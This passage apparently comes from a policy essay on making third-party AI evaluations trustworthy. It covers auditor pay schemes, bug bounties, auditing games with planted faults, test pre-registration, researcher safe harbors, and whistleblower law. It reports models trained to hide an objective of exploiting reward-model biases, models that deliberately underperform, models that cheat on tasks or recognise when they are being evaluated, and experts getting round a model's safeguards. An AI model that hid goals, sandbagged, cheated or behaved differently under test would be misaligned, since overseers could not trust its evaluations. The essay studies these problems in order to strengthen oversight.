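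Suppose a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and a careless one never does. The government can pay 1.2 for each catch, or it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second arrangement "vigilant incentives." When companies adapt to their auditor, the auditor's profit is:

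| Auditor | What companies do | Paid per catch | Paid unless it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Behave safely | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Careless | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

If auditors are paid for each fault they catch, a thorough auditor deters companies from cutting corners, finds nothing and loses money. Auditors then learn to be careless, and companies go back to cutting corners. A bigger reward doesn't help, because a thorough auditor still has nothing to catch. Under vigilant incentives, the thorough auditor earns a small profit for keeping companies safe.

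The payment g has to satisfy

g > c/(1 − p²),

where c is the extra cost of thorough work and p is a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. The p is squared because companies compete in pairs, and an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both. If p is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If p is 50 percent, the payment has to exceed 1.33, since a careless auditor will sometimes keep the money by luck.

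The result depends on companies being easy to deter. If they cut corners no matter who audits them, auditors always have something to catch, and thorough auditing is worthwhile at a reward of 1.67 per catch, compared with 2.78 under vigilant incentives.

Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy strategies that seem to work for others. Vigilant incentives made thorough auditing much more common, but some auditors still became complacent once companies were behaving safely. Very large payments did harm by slowing projects whose benefits outweighed their risks.

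An auditor that misses a fault under this scheme loses only its payment, so the scheme is like a mild form of liability that can't bankrupt anyone. Its main weakness is that the government has to find out what the auditor missed. If a fault causes no visible damage for five years, a careless auditor keeps its payment for that long. Random repeat tests like Gujarat's back-checks could expose some misses sooner.

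### Bounties for outsiders

Many technology companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each security weakness they report. OpenAI announced one in 2023. Bova and colleagues cite several studies which found that these programs reliably turn up weaknesses and cost about as much as hiring a few extra software engineers.

Bounties avoid the problem in the model because the company offers the reward itself and nobody punishes it for what the outsiders find. A developer can afford a generous bounty for faults it can repair cheaply and quietly, but not for findings that would prevent a release. Bova and colleagues therefore warn regulators against punishing companies based on bounty results. They also doubt that bounties can replace audits, because outsiders are good at finding particular weaknesses but may miss problems in a system's basic design.

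A government or foundation could offer a bounty for findings that the finder must publish. If only one evaluator could find the fault, the developer could offer that evaluator more than the bounty to keep quiet, but it couldn't easily pay thousands of strangers to do the same. The bounty would help only where someone has access to the evidence, though, as is true of rewards for employees who report fraud against the government.

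### Testing evaluators with planted faults

Planted faults, like the simulated cases some forensic laboratories use, can reveal what an evaluator misses without waiting for an accident. If evaluators know which case is the test, the result shows only how well they can work when careful, so the test must be hidden to also show how careful they normally are.

AI researchers have tried the open kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" by Marks and colleagues, in which one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behavior, examining its inner workings and searching its training data. Several teams found the objective, but the one without access to the training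 data failed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same kind of exercise to models that deliberately perform worse than they can.

One game with a few teams can't establish a reliable detection rate, but it does suggest that access matters a great deal. Most outside evaluators of frontier models have only the access of an ordinary user. A regulator could repeat the game with different levels of access to find out how much evaluators need.

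Published detection rates would also help readers judge a clean report. If a fault has a probability f of existing and an evaluator catches such faults with probability d, the chance that the fault is there despite a clean report is

f(1 − d)/(1 − fd).

If f is 20 percent and an evaluator catches 60 percent of such faults, a model with a clean report still has a 9 percent chance of having the fault. If the evaluator catches 90 percent, the chance is about 2 percent. The formula assumes that the evaluator never hides a fault it has found. Estimating d also takes many tests. An evaluator that caught 12 of 20 planted faults could plausibly have a true rate from 36 to 81 percent. The test set should also include some models without faults, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous.

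Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Hidden tests would also be hard to arrange for an evaluator working inside a developer, because the developer would have to help plant the fault and could warn the evaluator. Accurate detection rates would help an insurer facing a $300 million loss find the evaluator that missed the fewest faults, but a developer that wanted a clean report could use the same rates to find the one that missed the most.

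## Making unfavorable results hard to withhold

Even an evaluator that is independent, well paid and good at finding faults may change nothing if the developer can keep the findings from the public. Some remedies therefore try to ensure that bad results become public, without changing how the evaluator is chosen.

### Who can block a report

OpenAI had the legal right to block parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol but apparently didn't use it. METR says it could freely publish anything based only on public information, and that it's reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets.

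A veto can mislead readers even if the developer never uses it on the report they are reading, because they can't know whether the developer blocked a harsher report by another evaluator. The contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 also make the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to say that OpenAI had blocked its work. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people would still be using the model by then.

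In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, OpenAI said that outside testers needed approval to publish pre-release results. It also said it had "the final say" on what went into its system cards, though it showed testers its summaries first. Another company said it had promised to publish an independent report without redactions, but it also ticked the option that lets the company redact the report, so it's unclear what it had promised.

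The November 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators weaken the veto. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affected its conclusions and can report when OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Transluce has editorial control over its own report and can take a dispute about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. These terms make it much harder to hide that something is missing, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence that would persuade a skeptical reader, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its research speed.

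OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators also include "responsible disclosure periods," which give it time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days for the same reason. The delay protects users during the repair, but a frontier model can be replaced in less time. Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol 69 days after METR published its report, so if METR had waited another 90 days, the report would have come out three weeks after Sol was replaced. An evaluator could avoid this by announcing early that a serious fault exists and publishing the details after the repair.

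### Registering a test in advance

Drug companies have to register many of their trials before they know the results, but AI developers have no such duty. An AI registry would need detailed entries because small changes in a test can change its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

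OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, on what system, with what budget, and how they checked for problems such as cheating. A registry could ask for the same information before the test. An entry for an invented hacking test might look like this:

| What the entry fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards off, the model can't break into company networks on its own |
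| Version | The release candidate of March 2, plus any later version the developer releases instead |
| Tools | A command line and the developer's own agent software, with no internet access |
| Attempts | 20 on each of 10 simulated networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Cheating | Counts as failure, with the number of cases reported separately |
| Threshold | The claim is false if the model breaks into three or more networks |
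| Publication | On release day or 60 days after the last attempt, whichever comes first |

Suppose the model has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, whichever network it attacks. With 20 attempts per network, it has a 99 percent chance of breaking into at least three. With five attempts per network, the chance is 40 percent. Without a registered number of attempts, a developer could stop after five per network and honestly report that the model stayed below the threshold.

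The rule on cheating can matter even more, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so registration would have made the lowest estimate, about 11 hours, the main result. It wouldn't have made that figure reliable, and readers would have learned less if METR had published it alone. A registry should therefore let evaluators add other analyses if they label them as additions. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want reports to separate planned tests from later exploration.

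Registration is harder for AI than for medicine because a drug stays the same through years of trials, while a developer may change a model several times between the first test and the release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates. If each version needed its own entry, evaluators with only days to test would spend some of that time on paperwork. They could instead register a method once and apply it to every version, filing a dated notice whenever they changed the method.

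Some of the most useful testing can't follow a detailed plan. The UK institute's experts got around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, using an attack they could hardly have described before they invented it. But they could have registered how long they would try and promised to publish the outcome.

A public entry might also let developers train on the test or help models recognize it. Models already recognize tests fairly often. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model showed clear signs of suspecting an evaluation in 52 percent of samples. The registry could publish the date and purpose of each test but keep the tasks sealed. Someone would also have to check for entries without results, since thousands of drug trials have gone unreported despite a legal duty to report them.

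### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders who test public models don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they may still fear losing their accounts or ending up in court. A 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. According to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. The paper proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over good-faith research.

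A safe harbor for researchers is hard to design because someone checking whether a model will help build a weapon may type the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. It therefore needs conditions, such as requiring researchers to tell the developer promptly about any serious fault. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, received several requests for a safe harbor when it studied access to AI systems. It also warned that outside access could expose trade secrets, weaken controls against misuse and reveal private data.

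Uninvited researchers seem to have gained little legal protection since then. Kalkar and colleagues list eight American laws and bills on AI verification as of October 2026, and the main provisions they describe include no safe harbor. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining it, so either three days or three months with a model could qualify.

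The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from large online platforms if they show that they need it, though the platform can propose an alternative. Lawmakers could adapt this rule for AI companies, giving outsiders a way to request internal records that a safe harbor doesn't cover.

### When the evidence never arrives

Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" when it doesn't get the evidence it needs. The report would also state which requirements the system met, which it failed, and which the evaluator couldn't assess.

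Apollo's work at OpenAI could become an early example. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo can explain why, but OpenAI has no obligation to change its plans.

A customer should treat a finding of insufficient evidence as a warning, though not as proof of a fault. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious fault. Developers withhold evidence about half of the faulty models and, because they worry about trade secrets, about a tenth of the sound ones. That leaves 18 models with insufficient evidence, and 10 of them, or 56 percent, have the fault. A law could be stricter and treat the audit as unfinished until the evidence arrives. Similarly, the FDA refuses to approve a drug when the company's data don't persuade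 it.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees may be the only people who know what an evaluator didn't see. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company gave no details and didn't link the firings to METR.

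The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but wouldn't put that in writing. He says "talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she asked its IT staff to remove the access but they never did. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they also denied leaking concerns to the news site *The Information* about whether OpenAI could monitor Astra.

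Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal, and a company that shows evaluators its unreleased models needs its staff to follow the rules on confidential material. But the firings could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI was justified. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three did wrong, so a colleague who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI named METR as an embedded evaluator the following month.

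California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

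Outside evaluators and journalists aren't on that list, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who told METR more than the company allowed. The danger also has to be "specific and substantial," which may exclude a weakness in monitoring that hasn't yet caused harm. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act. Those rules can protect someone who goes public, but mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Neither law offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, as the US False Claims Act does.

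Legislators could add designated evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell. This would put few trade secrets at risk, because the evaluators already have a duty of confidentiality. It would also reduce uncertainty for people like Korbak, whose job includes talking to an evaluator.

### What compulsory publication could cost

A full report on a failed safeguard could teach criminals how to get around it. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and to a regulator or court if the company has to correct something. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could first respond to the findings or fix the problem, and the evaluator would then retest any repair.

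If results were published without dangerous or commercially sensitive details, people would learn that a safeguard had failed without learning how to break it. Whether this works depends on who decides what to leave out. If the developer decides, it can call an embarrassing finding confidential. The oversight body would be a better judge, although it may also prefer to avoid bad news.

Compulsory publication could also make developers test less. In the worked example, the developer would pay up to $13 million to search for a fault that it could repair cheaply and quietly. If it had to publish the fault even after repairing it, and the bad publicity cost $30 million, it would pay at most $7 million. If the publicity cost more than $65 million, it wouldn't search at all.

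A law could require a minimum set of tests, so that a developer couldn't avoid bad news by choosing not to look. Beyond those tests, the law could let the developer keep early experiments private and require it to publish only serious faults that remained in the model at release. The developer would then have a reason to test early, when it could still fix the faults it found.
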